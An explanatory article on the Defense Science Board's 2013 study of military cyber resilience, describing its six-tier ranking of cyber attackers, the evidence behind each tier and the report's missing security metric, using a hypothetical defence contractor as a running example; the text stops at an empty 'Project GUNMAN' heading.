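# The Defense Science Board's Six Tiers of Cyber Attackers (2013)

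## What was the Defense Science Board asked to study, and why?

The Defense Science Board's *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013) is a study of whether the US armed forces could still operate if a capable enemy attacked their computers. A task force of outside experts wrote it for the Department of Defense (DoD). The department wanted a way to measure how well a military system stands up to attack, but the task force could not find one. The task force also ranked cyber attackers in six tiers, which the department had not asked for. The tiers range from people who run other people's code to states that plant flaws in the products their targets will buy.

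### The Board and its standing

The Defense Science Board, established in 1956, was a standing federal advisory committee of specialists who gave the Secretary of Defense independent advice. According to the Board, the Defense Department would formally refer a question to it, and the Board would form a task force of its own members and other experts. The task force would then brief officials and deliver a written report with findings, recommendations and a suggested plan for carrying them out. The Board met in private, according to Defense One's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding* (2026).

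The Board's reports are not binding, and a tier number is a committee's judgement about an attacker. The title page of the 2013 study carries a notice that its conclusions and recommendations do not necessarily represent the department's official position. Paul Kaminski, who chaired the Board, endorsed every recommendation when he forwarded the study in October 2012, but he wrote for the Board, not the department.

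The Board no longer exists as a separate body. In April 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ended the service of members across the department's advisory committees through the Department of Defense's *Concluding Service of DoD Advisory Committee Members* (2025). In January 2026, he approved the Board's merger with the Defense Innovation Board into a new Science, Technology and Innovation Board. The department announced in *Establishment of Department of War Federal Advisory Committee-Science, Technical, and Innovation Board* (2026) that it would terminate the two old boards once the new one existed.

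### The commission of May 2011

William J. Lynn, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, signed the terms of reference on 19 May 2011. He asked the task force to find or define measures that would let the department evaluate and monitor how well its working systems withstand a cyber attack, and to identify ways to make those systems more resilient.

In his memorandum, Lynn divided this into smaller tasks. He asked the task force to analyze how various attacks would likely unfold and look for points where a system could detect them. It was then to test the resulting diagnostics on two or three military missions, comparing the risks from hardware, software, networks and people. Lynn also asked it to study tools that might predict a system's weaknesses and to survey how other fields, including insurance and finance, measure resilience.

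Lynn requested the study because US forces depended on information technology for much of their advantage, and an enemy who could corrupt it could take that advantage away. Over three decades the armed forces had connected almost every component they owned, and the Defense Science Board conceded that the planners had put function, connectivity and cost ahead of security. Lynn pointed out that very small defects, or small deliberate changes made at some point in a system's life, could have crippling effects and were hard to detect. An infected flash drive had recently led to the worst breach of US systems up to that time, and someone had copied thousands of classified documents onto CDs labelled as music. Besides protecting its systems, Lynn wanted the department to reduce its adversaries' confidence that their own secret operations against US systems would work.

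Lynn wrote that earlier attempts at measurement had "largely failed" because the subject was difficult, and he did not guarantee that this one would go better. If it did not, the task force was to describe the weaknesses of any measures it proposed and set out a process for improving them over time.

The report lists eleven earlier volumes of the Board's work that touched on cyber security, dating from October 1994 to February 2011. One, from 2005, dealt with the supply of high-performance microchips, and another, from 2007, dealt with foreign influence on the software that the Defense Department uses. The task force remarked, with some impatience, that the Board had repeatedly warned about growing threats and about the low priority that managers gave them.

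The new study defined "cyber" broadly, as all the digital automation that the department and its suppliers use. This includes weapons and their platforms, office networks, and logistics and personnel systems. The task force left out the rules for using offensive cyber weapons and the protection of civilian infrastructure, though it called both crucial.

### Some basic terms

A *vulnerability* is a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner does not want. For instance, some bicycle locks once had a badly shaped cylinder that could be turned with the barrel of a ballpoint pen. Such a flaw is a vulnerability even if no one ever exploits it.

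An *exploit* is the code or technique that uses the flaw. For the lock, it is the pen and the knack of twisting it. Once somebody has worked out an exploit, other people can copy it without understanding why it works. The task force reported that ready-made attack kits sold for between $40 and $4,000, and that almost anyone could use them to exploit a publicly described flaw that the owner had not yet fixed.

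A *patch* is a repair that the maker issues after learning of the flaw. The security updates a phone installs overnight are patches. A patch protects only the people who install it, so a flaw can stay dangerous for years after its maker has fixed it. Large organisations with old equipment are especially slow to install patches, and some of the department's machines ran software that no company still maintained.

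A *zero-day* is a vulnerability that an attacker has found before the maker knows about it. The name refers to the number of days the maker has had to prepare a fix. If a thief discovers the pen trick and keeps quiet, every lock of that model has a zero-day. No patch exists, and the owners have no particular reason to suspect a problem.

The *supply chain* is the series of people and firms that handle a product before and during its use. Bread goes through a farm, a mill, a bakery, a lorry and a shop, and somebody could tamper with it at any stage. For a military computer, the chain includes the chip's designers, the factory, the shippers and the technicians who maintain the machine, many of them abroad.

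A *red team* is a friendly group that attacks a system to test it. DoD red teams were small, had little time, and used tools that anyone could download. They still disrupted exercises so badly that the organisers typically had to restart without the cyber attack.

*Resilience* is the ability to provide acceptable operations despite disruption, whether caused by an accident or an enemy. For example, a hospital that loses mains power is resilient if it can run intensive care from a generator and postpone routine surgery. The report also gives a stricter definition, in which a resilient system continues or returns to *normal* operations. The difference matters because much of the study's advice accepts that an enemy will get in and that some functions will suffer, provided the essential ones keep working.

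### Who did the work, and from what evidence

The task force's co-chairs were James Gosler of Sandia National Laboratories, a US government nuclear weapons laboratory, and Lewis Von Thaer of the defence contractor General Dynamics. Gosler, a retired Navy Reserve captain, was responsible for creating the Naval Reserve's first information security unit in 1994, according to a biography from the Science, Technology and Innovation Board (2026). He is now a member of that board, which succeeded the Defense Science Board.

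According to Von Thaer's covering letter, there were 24 members. The membership list in the Defense Science Board report includes two retired admirals, the Cornell computer scientist Fred Schneider, and employees of Google, IBM, Boeing and Northrop Grumman. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, and the Defense Intelligence Agency sent advisers. These people knew the systems well, but some of them worked for companies that build such systems and could benefit from the new spending the report recommends.

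The task force heard more than 50 briefings from officials, intelligence agencies, companies, universities and national laboratories. The report's schedule dates the first session to 16 and 17 March 2011, two months before Lynn signed the terms of reference. That session focused mainly on measurement, and five of its nine talks had "metrics" or "measures" in their titles. Another, by Carl Landwehr of the National Science Foundation, was titled "Why This is So Hard?". Later sessions included red teams from the NSA and the Navy, intelligence analysts who tracked supply chain threats, and a Microsoft speaker on measuring security. The last scheduled briefings, in February 2012, covered deterrence and conventional forces. The task force stopped gathering information in August 2012.

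The report is based on the judgement of the task force's experienced members, who listened to other experienced people. It includes no experiments by the task force and no dataset of attacks from which a reader could derive the tiers. Some of the evidence is also not public. The task force prepared versions at several levels of classification, and in the public version, the counterintelligence appendix (Appendix 6) gives only a telephone number and an e-mail address for requesting access.

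### The missing metric

The task force spent several months studying how companies, universities and government bodies measure security. It concluded that no available metric directly determines or predicts how secure or resilient a given system is.

The main reason it gave is that small changes in software can have disproportionately large effects. An engineer can usually assume that a slightly thinner girder makes a slightly weaker bridge, and can interpolate between tests, but this does not work for software. An attacker who alters a few critical bits in the system that aims a weapon may make the weapon useless, while altering millions of bits in a less important program may hardly matter. Counting flaws or altered code is therefore a poor way to predict what will happen in battle.

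Past experience is also a poor guide, because a compromised system often keeps working. When investigators did find a successful intrusion, they frequently discovered that it had gone unnoticed for a year or more. An organisation that reports few break-ins may have good defences or may have failed to notice the intrusions. The task force also said that many tests can demonstrate a system's weakness but none will ever prove its security. A red team that fails to break in has shown only that it did not find a weakness.

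The report offers a plan for collecting data instead of the metric that Lynn wanted. It proposes two panels of charts for the Secretary of Defense. One would show whether the department had set up the means of measurement, beginning with shared definitions, since a count of "violations" is useless if two organisations mean different things by the word. The other would show performance, such as how long staff take to patch a system, detect an intruder or recover a machine after an attack. The task force expected about two years of data collection before anyone could begin to compare network designs. It also warned that badly chosen metrics might do as much harm as having none, because people try to improve whatever is measured.

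It makes sense for a large organisation to track these, but they measure how diligent its staff are. A department could patch every machine within a day and still be vulnerable to an enemy who had tampered with the chips.

A ranking of attackers helps with this gap, though it doesn't measure the system itself. Lynn had asked about resilience to various attacks and adversaries, and calling a system "secure" means little without saying against whom. No one can calculate the chance that a particular bicycle lock will survive the year, but a buyer can sensibly choose between one that stops a passer-by and one that holds up against a thief with power tools. Similarly, an official who cannot get a security score for a radar can still decide which attackers it has to withstand, what protection that requires and whether the department can afford it. The task force introduced its hierarchy as a common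 language for discussing the attackers, how to harden a system against them, the damage they could do and the right response.

Rosenzweig (2013), a former Homeland Security official, complained in *Defense Science Board Report on Advanced Cyber Threats* that much analysis of cyber threats was "episodic and anecdotal" and picked out the new method of ranking attackers as a notable feature of the board's report. He listed the method among the recommendations, but it is not one of the seven that the task force numbered. The task force based those recommendations on the tiers and used them to specify what each measure is meant to stop.

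The task force treated risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence, and divided threat into an adversary's intent and capability. The tiers rank only capability, so an official cannot tell from them whether a capable state wants to attack, how likely it is to succeed against a particular system, or how bad the result would be.

The task force also warned the department against using the tiers as a pass-fail standard, such as a requirement that "System X" be safe from a Tier III–IV attacker, meaning one who can discover previously unknown flaws. Testers would have to certify the system against vulnerabilities they had not found, which the task force considered infeasible. It preferred requirements that testers can check, such as whether a system can switch to another communications path or keep working in a reduced mode.

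## What are the six tiers?

The task force ranked attackers by their skill and resources. It grouped the six tiers into three pairs by how attackers obtain vulnerabilities. Attackers in Tiers I and II mainly use vulnerabilities that are already public. Those in Tiers III and IV have enough money and expertise to discover unreported ones. Attackers in Tiers V and VI can create vulnerabilities, even in systems that are otherwise strongly protected.

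If the attackers were bicycle thieves, those in the lowest two tiers would have learned from a video how to open a lock with a pen. Those in the middle two would take the lock apart and find a new trick. Those in the top two would arrange for the factory to make locks that open with a second key.

The report's chapter on the threat first groups attackers slightly differently, into people who rely on others for malicious code, people who build their own tools, and people who create vulnerabilities. The second group includes those who build tools for published flaws, which would put Tier II with Tiers III and IV. Later on the same page, however, the task force divides the threat into three levels of two tiers each, and its advice on defence follows those pairs.

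The Defense Science Board defined the individual tiers as follows:

| Tier | Who belongs | What they can do | What separates them from the tier below |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | People who rely on others, often called "script kiddies" | Run code and follow attack plans that other people devised, using known exploits | (Lowest tier) |
| II | People with more experience | Build their own tools for publicly known vulnerabilities | They can write malicious code |
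| III | People who steal personal and corporate data to sell to criminals | Use attacks that defenders do not yet know about, and hide inside a system | They do not depend on published flaws |
| IV | Criminal or state professionals, organised and well funded | Work in teams to discover new vulnerabilities and develop exploits | They work on a larger scale |
| V | State actors | Create vulnerabilities in commercial products and services before the target starts using them | They can plant a flaw where none existed |
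| VI | States | Combine cyber operations with all their other military and intelligence means | They also use spies and physical access, and can run many operations at once |

### Tiers I and II: using known vulnerabilities

To illustrate the tiers, suppose a defence contractor makes navigation units for military aircraft. It has a public website, an office network, a chief engineer who keeps the designs, and an overseas chip supplier.

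Tier I attackers depend on other people for the malicious code, the means of delivering it and the plan of attack. The task force thought they wanted to brag as much as to cause specific damage. At the contractor, the attacker might be a teenager who downloads an attack kit with no idea how it works and runs it against thousands of websites. The contractor has not installed a patch released months ago, so the teenager gets in, replaces the home page with a joke and sends a screenshot to friends. If the contractor had installed the patch, the attack would have failed, and the teenager could only have looked for another kit.

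Tier II attackers can write some malicious code themselves and tend to have a definite goal, such as stealing business or financial data. For example, a fraudster reads a public notice about a flaw in the contractor's payroll software. No kit for it exists yet, so the fraudster writes a program to exploit the flaw and copy the employees' bank details. This takes more skill than the teenager has, and security software that recognises popular kits may miss a new program. But the fraudster still needs a flaw that someone else has described, and a contractor that patches quickly can close it.

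The task force believed that a well-run defence could deal with Tiers I and II. Few organisations run their defences that well, though. According to the Defense Science Board, the DoD's own red teams invariably got into the department's networks with methods from these two tiers. An intruder who did the same could degrade network connections, corrupt data or gather intelligence.

The task force noted that low-tier attackers can also use sophisticated techniques that other people have developed and exposed. If an expert team's software leaks onto the internet, a Tier I teenager can run it. The teenager stays in Tier I, because the tier describes what an attacker can do without that kind of help.

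### Tiers III and IV: discovering unknown vulnerabilities

A Tier III attacker can find flaws before they are made public. Suppose a thief studies the program that the contractor's staff use to log in from home, and finds a flaw that its maker has missed. This flaw is a zero-day, so no patch exists for the contractor to install. The thief enters the network, copies the chief engineer's designs and sells them.

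The task force's description of Tier III fits this thief closely. The task force says these attackers target corporate executives and other key users in government and industry. They often use data-mining tools, which search large collections of data for patterns, and are skilled at installing *rootkits*.

A rootkit is software that lets an intruder interfere with how a computer works, often to stay hidden. To list the files on a machine, the contractor's security program sends a request to the operating system. A rootkit can intercept that request and remove its own files from the results, so the security program finds nothing wrong.

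The report distinguishes two kinds of rootkit. A *user-mode* rootkit runs alongside ordinary applications and intercepts their requests to the operating system. A *kernel-mode* rootkit changes the kernel, the core of the operating system, which ordinary users normally cannot alter. The task force considered the kernel the ideal place for a rootkit because interception is most reliable at the lowest level.

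In the report's table, Tier III attackers focus on discovering and using "unknown malicious code", an odd phrase by which the task force probably meant code that exploits flaws the defenders do not know about. The table lists the discovery of new vulnerabilities under Tier IV, which could suggest that Tier III attackers lack that ability, but the executive summary attributes it to both tiers.

The Tier III definition also includes a motive, selling stolen data to other criminals, although the task force meant the tiers to rank capability. Someone with the same skills who broke in out of curiosity or for a government would not match the wording. It makes more sense to put that person in Tier III based on skill and treat the motive as describing the typical attacker in that tier.

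Tier IV attackers do much the same work as Tier III attackers, but in larger, well-organised teams. The task force called scale "a major distinction" between the two tiers. Tier IV is the first tier whose definition mentions states, though it also includes criminal organisations.

At the contractor, a Tier IV team might have one group looking for flaws, another writing exploits and a third reading the stolen documents. If the contractor discovers the break-in and fixes the flaw in the login program, the team may have another flaw ready to exploit in the e-mail server, while the lone thief would have to start again. The team can also spend months on a single company or attack several of its competitors at the same time.

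The report gives no minimum team size for Tier IV, so three skilled criminals who share their discoveries could reasonably go in Tier III or Tier IV. But attackers in both tiers work through internet access and need a flaw that is already in the software. If the contractor's login program had no flaw, the thief and the team would both have to find one in other software.

### Tiers V and VI: creating vulnerabilities

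A Tier V attacker can create flaws in products and services. The report describes states with an active program to "influence" commercial products and services during design, development or manufacturing, and states that can interfere with products in the supply chain. They insert malicious software or modified hardware, which the task force compared to a time bomb, and exploit it later.

In the contractor's case, a foreign government might arrange for the overseas supplier to alter a chip in the navigation unit. The unit passes all its tests and goes into an aircraft. Years later, the chip receives a certain signal and the unit begins to give false positions. Patching would not help the contractor, because the attacker never needs to enter its network.

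The report distinguishes *inherent* flaws, which all complex systems have, from *operationally introduced* flaws, which attackers create. Attackers in the lower four tiers exploit inherent flaws, while those in the top two can exploit both kinds.

Tier VI attackers can use every means that a state has. The report's examples are spies who use bribery and blackmail, and "close-access" methods, which involve getting physically or electronically near the target. The definition also requires the state to be able to achieve a specific political, military or economic outcome, and to do so at scale.

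Suppose a Tier VI state wants to keep the air force's planes on the ground during the first week of a war. It blackmails one of the contractor's technicians into revealing which navigation units will go to which squadrons. Its agents then open a crate during shipping and swap some of the units for altered ones. Meanwhile, other teams do similar work at the fuel pump supplier and at the company that runs the air force's communications. The state may need only some of these operations to succeed.

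The task force acknowledged that Tier VI methods, given enough time, could arguably penetrate "most any target", but noted that this is expensive. Operations that combine spies, physical access and software are complex and can take a long time. A state that managed one of them against the contractor would belong in Tier VI only if it had enough money, people and equipment to run many at once.

The top two tiers therefore differ in both their methods and the number of operations they can sustain, and a state could be ahead in one and behind in the other. A small country with excellent spies might corrupt a technician at one company but be unable to do the same at ten. The task force did not specify how many simultaneous operations separate the two tiers.

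The task force did not distinguish strictly between Tiers V and VI in its recommendations. In the table, only Tier VI attackers conduct full-spectrum operations, but the first recommendation is for nuclear forces that can withstand a "full-spectrum Tier V-VI attack". The task force generally planned for the two tiers together, so it had little need to decide which one a given state belonged to.

### The pyramid

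The Defense Science Board drew the tiers as a pyramid with Tier I at the bottom. The width of each level suggests how many attackers can operate there. A vast number of parties have Tier I and II capabilities, while only a few states reach Tiers V and VI. The report names the United States, China and Russia as examples. For Russia, it cites a history of Project GUNMAN, a Soviet operation that bugged American typewriters in the 1970s and early 1980s.

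The pyramid also gives a dollar figure for each tier, the nominal investment needed to operate at that level. According to the executive summary, attackers in the top two tiers can invest billions of dollars and years of work. A Tier I attacker needs only enough money to buy a ready-made kit.

These figures describe the cost of acquiring a capability, not the cost of a single attack. A state, for example, has to train engineers, recruit spies and gain access to suppliers before it can alter the contractor's chips. The word "nominal" also suggests that the figures are rough guides, so a criminal group does not move up a tier as soon as its budget passes a certain amount.

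The height of the pyramid represents capability, but people sometimes use it to represent harm. For example, Dennis McCallam of Northrop Grumman introduced the Board's tiers while moderating a panel on cyber threats. In The CyberWire's account of the panel, *The global threat landscape*, the tiers range in severity from nuisances in Tier I to existential threats in Tier VI.

The tier definitions do not rank attacks by the harm they do. The task force separately defined an *existential cyber attack* as one that could do enough widespread damage for the government potentially to lose control of the country. A Tier VI state could carry out a small theft, while a Tier I attacker could seriously harm patients by shutting down a hospital whose computers lack an old patch.

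### Why a strong attacker can look like a weak one

The task force also said that higher-tier attackers use the lowest level of technique that will achieve their aim. They usually try lower-tier exploits first and turn to their most advanced capabilities only if those fail.

Suppose the Tier VI state wants to read the contractor's e-mail. If the contractor has left an old flaw unpatched, the state can use the same kit as the teenager and has no reason to alter a chip or blackmail a technician. A simple attack is cheaper and keeps the state's better methods secret. Once a defender finds an altered chip, other defenders know what to look for, and the state may lose an operation that took years to prepare.

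The simple attack also helps the state avoid notice, because so many people use Tier I and II methods that its activity can "hide" among theirs, as the task force put it. The contractor's investigators might find the kit, assume a teenager was responsible and close the case.

It is hard to infer an attacker's tier from a single attack. A state may use a crude method because it does not need a better one, and someone using a sophisticated tool may have merely downloaded it. Investigators can often tell which method the attacker used, but they need other evidence, such as the choice of targets over several years, to judge what else the attacker could have done.

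It also means basic security is useful against strong attackers, even though it cannot keep them out. If the contractor installs the missing patch, the state will have to use up a zero-day or risk sending a spy.

The task force also noted that a state might employ proxies outside the government to carry out its attacks, which would give a middle-tier organisation access to higher-tier capabilities. The Defense Science Board advised the DoD to expect adversaries to use such proxies.

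For example, the foreign government that altered the contractor's chips might tell a criminal gang how to activate them. The gang could then disable an aircraft, although it could never have planted the flaw itself. The gang's own skills would put it in Tier III, but the air force would face the effects of a Tier V operation. The report does not specify which tier the gang belongs in.

The task force acknowledged that proxies blur its distinctions. It thought this especially likely in countries that are less concerned than the United States with keeping the state separate from business and the rest of society. In such a country, an engineer might work for a private company by day and an intelligence service at night, using the same computer for both. To assign the engineer a tier, an analyst would first have to find out how much help the engineer was getting from the service.

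## How did the report justify the lines between the tiers?

The task force justified the lines between its six tiers in a few pages, mainly by defining each tier and giving examples. It cited statistics only for the bottom of the hierarchy. For the top, it relied on a few government documents, a declassified Soviet operation and its members' judgement.

### From Tier I to Tier II: writing the code

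The task force separated people who build their own tools from those who run other people's code because the builders have "a greater depth of experience".

The report's figures show how common low-tier attacks were. According to the Defense Science Board, the security company Symantec reported that its software had blocked more than 5.5 billion attacks in 2011. Symantec also counted nearly 5,000 new vulnerabilities that year and found that the average breach exposed 1.1 million identities. The task force added that over 400 million variants of malicious software had tried to exploit those vulnerabilities, 40% more than in 2010, and that attack kits were cheap. These last two claims come after the footnote to Symantec, so they may not come from Symantec.

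There were roughly 80,000 variants for each new vulnerability, so attackers were evidently reusing the same flaws many times. This fits the wide base of the pyramid, but it doesn't help justify the line between Tiers I and II, because a count of attacks doesn't show who wrote the code. A count of blocked attacks also leaves out attacks that Symantec's software failed to recognise, which probably include many from Tiers III and IV.

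The task force also reproduced a chart from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, showing that network defense software had grown enormously while the amount of code in an average successful attack had hardly changed. One person with modest skills could therefore plausibly write an effective tool.

The examples for Tiers I and II don't fit the definitions well. The task force's example of a Tier I threat was phishing, in which a stranger sends an e-mail containing malicious code. Its example for Tier II was spear-phishing, in which the e-mail seems to come from someone the victim knows. The difference between them is the disguise, and a teenager could e-mail a downloaded program to a contractor's chief engineer under a colleague's name without writing any code.

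People who write their own tools also vary widely in skill. In *Taxonomies of Cyber Adversaries and Attacks*, Meyers, Powers and Faissol (2009) surveyed earlier classifications of hackers and proposed eight classes of their own. They gave a low skill rating to "cyber punks", who write limited scripts for themselves, and a high one to the coders who write the tools that novices use. Both groups belong in Tier II if they work only from published flaws.

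### From Tier II to Tier III: finding the flaw

This line is easier to understand because patching can't stop an attack on a flaw that nobody has reported. The task force concluded that defending against known vulnerabilities was not enough against Tiers III and IV.

The report also explained why there are always more flaws to find. Commercial operating systems had grown to nearly 50 million lines of code, and complex chips had over two billion transistors. Testing one such system fully would take years. Automated tools caught only about a third of the bugs that people eventually found in a program, according to the Defense Science Board's *Mission Impact of Foreign Influence on DoD Software* (2007), so an attacker could look for the rest.

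The task force did not estimate how many attackers could discover new vulnerabilities. Symantec's figure of nearly 5,000 new vulnerabilities in a year comes to about 14 a day. Many of the people who found them were presumably researchers or the products' makers, but the number still suggests that the skill was not especially rare. The task force gave no evidence for how sharply the pyramid should narrow at Tier III.

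Patches also make it hard to separate Tier II from Tier III. In 2007, the Defense Science Board warned that attackers could work backwards from a patch to the flaw faster than administrators could test and install the patch. If the maker of the contractor's e-mail program issues a patch without describing what it repairs, an attacker can compare the old and new versions, work out the flaw and attack every company that has not yet updated. A fix is available, which suggests Tier II, but the attacker had to find the flaw without a public description, which suggests Tier III.

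### From Tier III to Tier IV: working in teams

The task force separated Tier IV from Tier III by organisation and scale, and its main evidence was Flame, a virus that had recently been discovered. It rated Flame as Tier IV because the software was highly complex and had most likely needed a well-funded professional team. It gave no example of a Tier III attack for comparison.

Complex software is reasonable evidence of a team, but one person can combine parts that other people wrote. Simple software can also come from a large team. Individuals also move between tiers. Meyers and colleagues describe professional criminals who may be "guns for hire", often for organised crime. If the thief who robbed the contractor alone in March joined a gang in April, he would move up from Tier III to Tier IV without learning anything new.

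A team can still be a different problem for the defender because it can keep going, which is a better argument for the line than the complexity of Flame. In 2007, the Board observed that organised attackers can search indefinitely for zero-days, missing patches and badly configured systems. The contractor might outlast the thief, who has to earn a living, but it has less chance against a salaried team with a budget.

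### From Tier IV to Tier V: making the flaw

The 2013 task force said little about why an attacker would create a vulnerability when so many already exist. The Board had answered this in 2007, when it pointed out that a maker might fix an accidental bug before an enemy needed it. A state that wants to ground an air force on a particular day can't count on the bug still being there, so it has a reason to plant its own.

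The Board added that some targets have no network connection or no known flaw. To reach them, an attacker must get physically close or introduce a flaw at some point in the product's life. According to the Board, this "separates the hacker from the sophisticated adversary".

Besides Project GUNMAN, the 2013 task force cited a 2010 conference paper by researchers in Zhengzhou, China, that outlined how to develop secretly modified hardware, which is evidence of interest in the method. It also cited counterfeit parts that had entered DoD systems through commercial suppliers, as evidence that bad parts could get through. Neither example shows a state planting a flaw in a modern product.

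It is also hard to see why Tier V should contain only states, since criminals and employees can create vulnerabilities without one. The task force itself mentioned that criminals routinely fit altered card readers to cash machines to steal customers' details. Meyers and colleagues describe an employee, Michael Lauffenberger, who planted a *logic bomb*, code that does its damage later, in a system he had designed. He meant it to delete data so that he could come to his company's rescue.

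The cost is uncertain too. The 2013 task force cited billions of dollars, but the Board said in 2007 that an adversary could introduce malicious code inexpensively, and that writing software, unlike making chips, requires only talented people. Both statements can be true if the billions pay for a national programme that can reach many well-protected systems, but in that case a smaller group could still plant a single flaw for much less.

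The task force's plan for deterrence depended on the restriction to states. The task force believed deterrence would remain viable only because the few actors at this level were states with a lot to lose.

The task force also sometimes described the line as the point where attackers go beyond malicious software sent over the internet. This does not match its own examples. It rated the software used in the 2008 breach of classified US networks as Tier IV, although that breach began with an infected flash drive.

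### From Tier V to Tier VI: using every means, many times over

The task force thought that a state using Tier VI methods could eventually get into almost any target, so a single success would not show much about the state's capability. This is a reason to also ask how many such operations the state can run at once.

The argument makes sense, but the task force offered no evidence about how many operations any state was running. Its example of a Tier VI operation, GUNMAN, involved sixteen typewriters at two diplomatic missions. The task force first called scale "one of the major discriminators" between the two tiers, but later described the resources for many simultaneous operations as *the* discriminator.

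The methods of Tiers V and VI also overlap. A Tier V state influences products during design or manufacturing, which may require a bribed engineer or a false company. These are the human methods that supposedly mark Tier VI. In 2007, the Board listed both spies and cover companies among the tools of a state that wants to attack a computer system.

One way to separate Tiers V and VI is by where the product is made, although the 2013 task force did not make this distinction. The 2007 study noted that an adversary with "home court advantage" can tamper with software more safely and cheaply when it controls the production. A state could reach Tier V by giving orders to a factory on its own territory. To alter a product made in another country, it would usually need the agents and secret access of Tier VI. This distinction would define the line more clearly than an unspecified number of operations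 does.

### The countries at the top

The task force supported its examples of countries in the top two tiers with two footnotes for China and one for Russia. It gave none for the United States, which it described elsewhere as a leader in offensive cyber capabilities.

The task force's two sources for China are a 2011 report to Congress, *Foreign Spies Stealing US Economic Secrets in Cyber Space*, and testimony that General Keith Alexander gave to the Senate Armed Services Committee in March 2012. The task force cited no particular page or passage in either, and did not explain how they support placing China in the top two tiers. Stealing economic secrets does not necessarily require creating a vulnerability, since Tier III attackers also steal corporate data.

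Elsewhere, the task force cited a 2011 paper from the US Army's staff college as its source for Chinese writings on disabling American command and surveillance systems during a war. Those writings are evidence of intent, which the tiers do not measure.

For Russia, the footnote cites Sharon Maneki's 2009 history of GUNMAN, written for the NSA. In that operation, the Soviet Union bugged typewriters between 1976 and 1984, almost thirty years before the task force published its ranking. Russia may well have kept the skills, but the history doesn't show what it could do in 2013.

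The ranking of all three countries could be correct, and the classified versions of the report may contain stronger evidence for it, but readers of the public version have to take it on trust.

### Loose wording and unexplained prices

The threat chapter's three classes of attacker don't match the three pairs of tiers. The middle class consists of people who can build tools for known flaws "as well as discovering new vulnerabilities". This may mean that members need both abilities, in which case Tier II attackers don't belong to any of the three classes.

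In their covering letters, Kaminski and the co-chairs divided the problem in yet another way, into defending against known vulnerabilities, hindering adversaries who try to introduce new ones, and deterring the most sophisticated attackers. They did not separately mention the unknown vulnerabilities that attackers in Tiers III and IV discover.

The definition of Tier III mixes skill with motive, as earlier classifications had done. In 1985 Landreth, himself a hacker, listed five kinds of hacker, of which the "thieves" were the most sophisticated and the ones who usually made a profit. Meyers and colleagues avoided the problem by using a table with separate columns for skill, maliciousness, motivation and method. In it, professional criminals and state-sponsored attackers have the same very high skill but different motives. But four columns do not produce the single ranking the task force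 wanted.

The task force did not explain how it arrived at the pyramid's dollar figures, how many years of investment they cover, or whether they include the cost of spy agencies and factories that a state already has. A country with a large chip industry could presumably reach Tier V for much less than a country without one.

The task force estimated the cost of its own recommendations more carefully. It placed them in annual cost bands, from under $50 million to over $500 million, and gave the expected time in months.

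### Where the idea came from

The task force presented the hierarchy as its own work and did not credit an earlier scheme when introducing it, though parts of the idea appear in the Board's previous studies.

The Defense Science Board's *Protecting the Homeland* (2001) distinguished hackers from a "sophisticated, nation state adversary" and concluded that the DoD could not defend itself against the latter. It also warned of intruders who enter quietly and leave behind something to use months or years later, such as a logic bomb or a hidden way back in. This resembles the later idea of a created vulnerability, but these intruders add their code after breaking into a working system, while a Tier V attacker can add it before the customer receives the system.

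The 2001 study also has firmer numbers on low-tier attacks than the 2013 report. NSA red teams had carried out 37 exercises against DoD networks in three and a half years, using only tools and techniques from the internet. The Defense Science Board reported that 99% of the attacks went undetected. Detecting just one of 37 attacks would lower that figure to 97%, so the Board may have been counting individual attacks within the exercises.

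The tiers leave out a distinction from 2001, when the Board reproduced a grid from the research company Gartner that rated people by both technical skill and knowledge of an organisation's internal processes. The grid counted someone with little skill but a lot of inside knowledge as a significant threat, and a skilled outsider without that knowledge as an insignificant one. The six tiers have no separate place for an insider acting alone, so a disgruntled technician at the contractor might rank in Tier I by skill yet be able to do more damage than a Tier III thief.

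The 2007 study is much closer to the tiers. The Board separated accidental bugs from planted flaws and wrote that states could use a "full spectrum" of intelligence methods. It also gave a historical reason for treating states differently. Before the internet, an attacker usually had to get physically close to a computer, which took the resources of an intelligence service and was hard to repeat on a large scale. The internet let ordinary hackers carry out attacks too.

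The 2007 study also sorted attacks into three groups, but by target and sponsor. Some attacks spread across the internet and hit the DoD by chance. Others came from individuals who targeted the DoD without a sponsor or a political motive. The rest came from dedicated, potentially well-funded adversaries. The Board discussed a different response to each group, as the 2013 task force later did for each pair of tiers.

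James Gosler, the 2013 co-chair, had worked on related problems for decades, in jobs that required him to think like a very capable attacker. According to CISAC's *U.S. Intelligence Transformation* (2007), a notice for a talk he gave at Stanford University, he joined Sandia in 1979 and developed ways of attacking cryptographic and nuclear weapon systems. In 1989 the NSA invited him to be its first visiting scientist from Sandia, and he later managed Sandia's Software Adversarial Analysis Department.

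Gosler gave a talk in December 2007 subtitled "The Digital Dimension". The Board's study from that September quotes a work with the same title on why attackers had gained such an advantage over defenders. Gosler probably wrote that work, which would connect him to the Board's thinking before he led the 2013 task force but would not show that he invented the six tiers.

### Why the lines may be useful anyway

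The lines between the tiers do not have to match natural divisions between attackers. A school that admits children by date of birth needs a cut-off to plan its classes, even though children born on 31 August are not very different from those born on 1 September.

*Categorizing Threat*, a report from Sandia National Laboratories, similarly treats threats as a continuous range and divides them into a few levels to make them easier to analyse. But it bases those levels on measurable attributes, which the 2013 tiers mostly lack.

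The best argument for the 2013 scheme is that each pair of tiers calls for a different kind of response. Good routine security can stop Tiers I and II. The Department of Defense also has to limit the damage from Tiers III and IV, and it has to deter Tiers V and VI. An official with a fixed budget can use these distinctions without knowing exactly how many people are in a criminal gang or how much a foreign intelligence service spends.

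This defence covers only two of the five lines, between Tiers II and III and between Tiers IV and V. The task force proposed the same response to both tiers in each pair (I and II, III and IV, V and VI), so three levels would have worked nearly as well as six for planning.

Even the line between Tiers II and III matters less in the recommendations than in the definitions. In its strategy, the task force grouped Tiers I to IV as threats whose impact the department should minimise, and Tiers V and VI as threats it should deter. The line between Tiers IV and V therefore has the greatest practical consequences. If an attacker could create vulnerabilities but had no territory or government to threaten, the task force would have wrongly grouped it with the threats to deter.

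## What does it mean to create a vulnerability rather than find one?

Attackers who look for existing flaws depend on the maker's mistakes. Someone who creates a vulnerability can choose what it does and when, but needs access to the product first.

A Defense Science Board study of military electronics (2017) divided this kind of attack into four steps. The attacker learns about the target and its suppliers, designs the malicious hardware or software, inserts it, and eventually activates it. An attack can be cheap at one step and expensive at another. This matters for the 2013 task force's claim that attackers in the top two tiers can spend billions of dollars and years of work creating vulnerabilities.

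### Project GUNMAN

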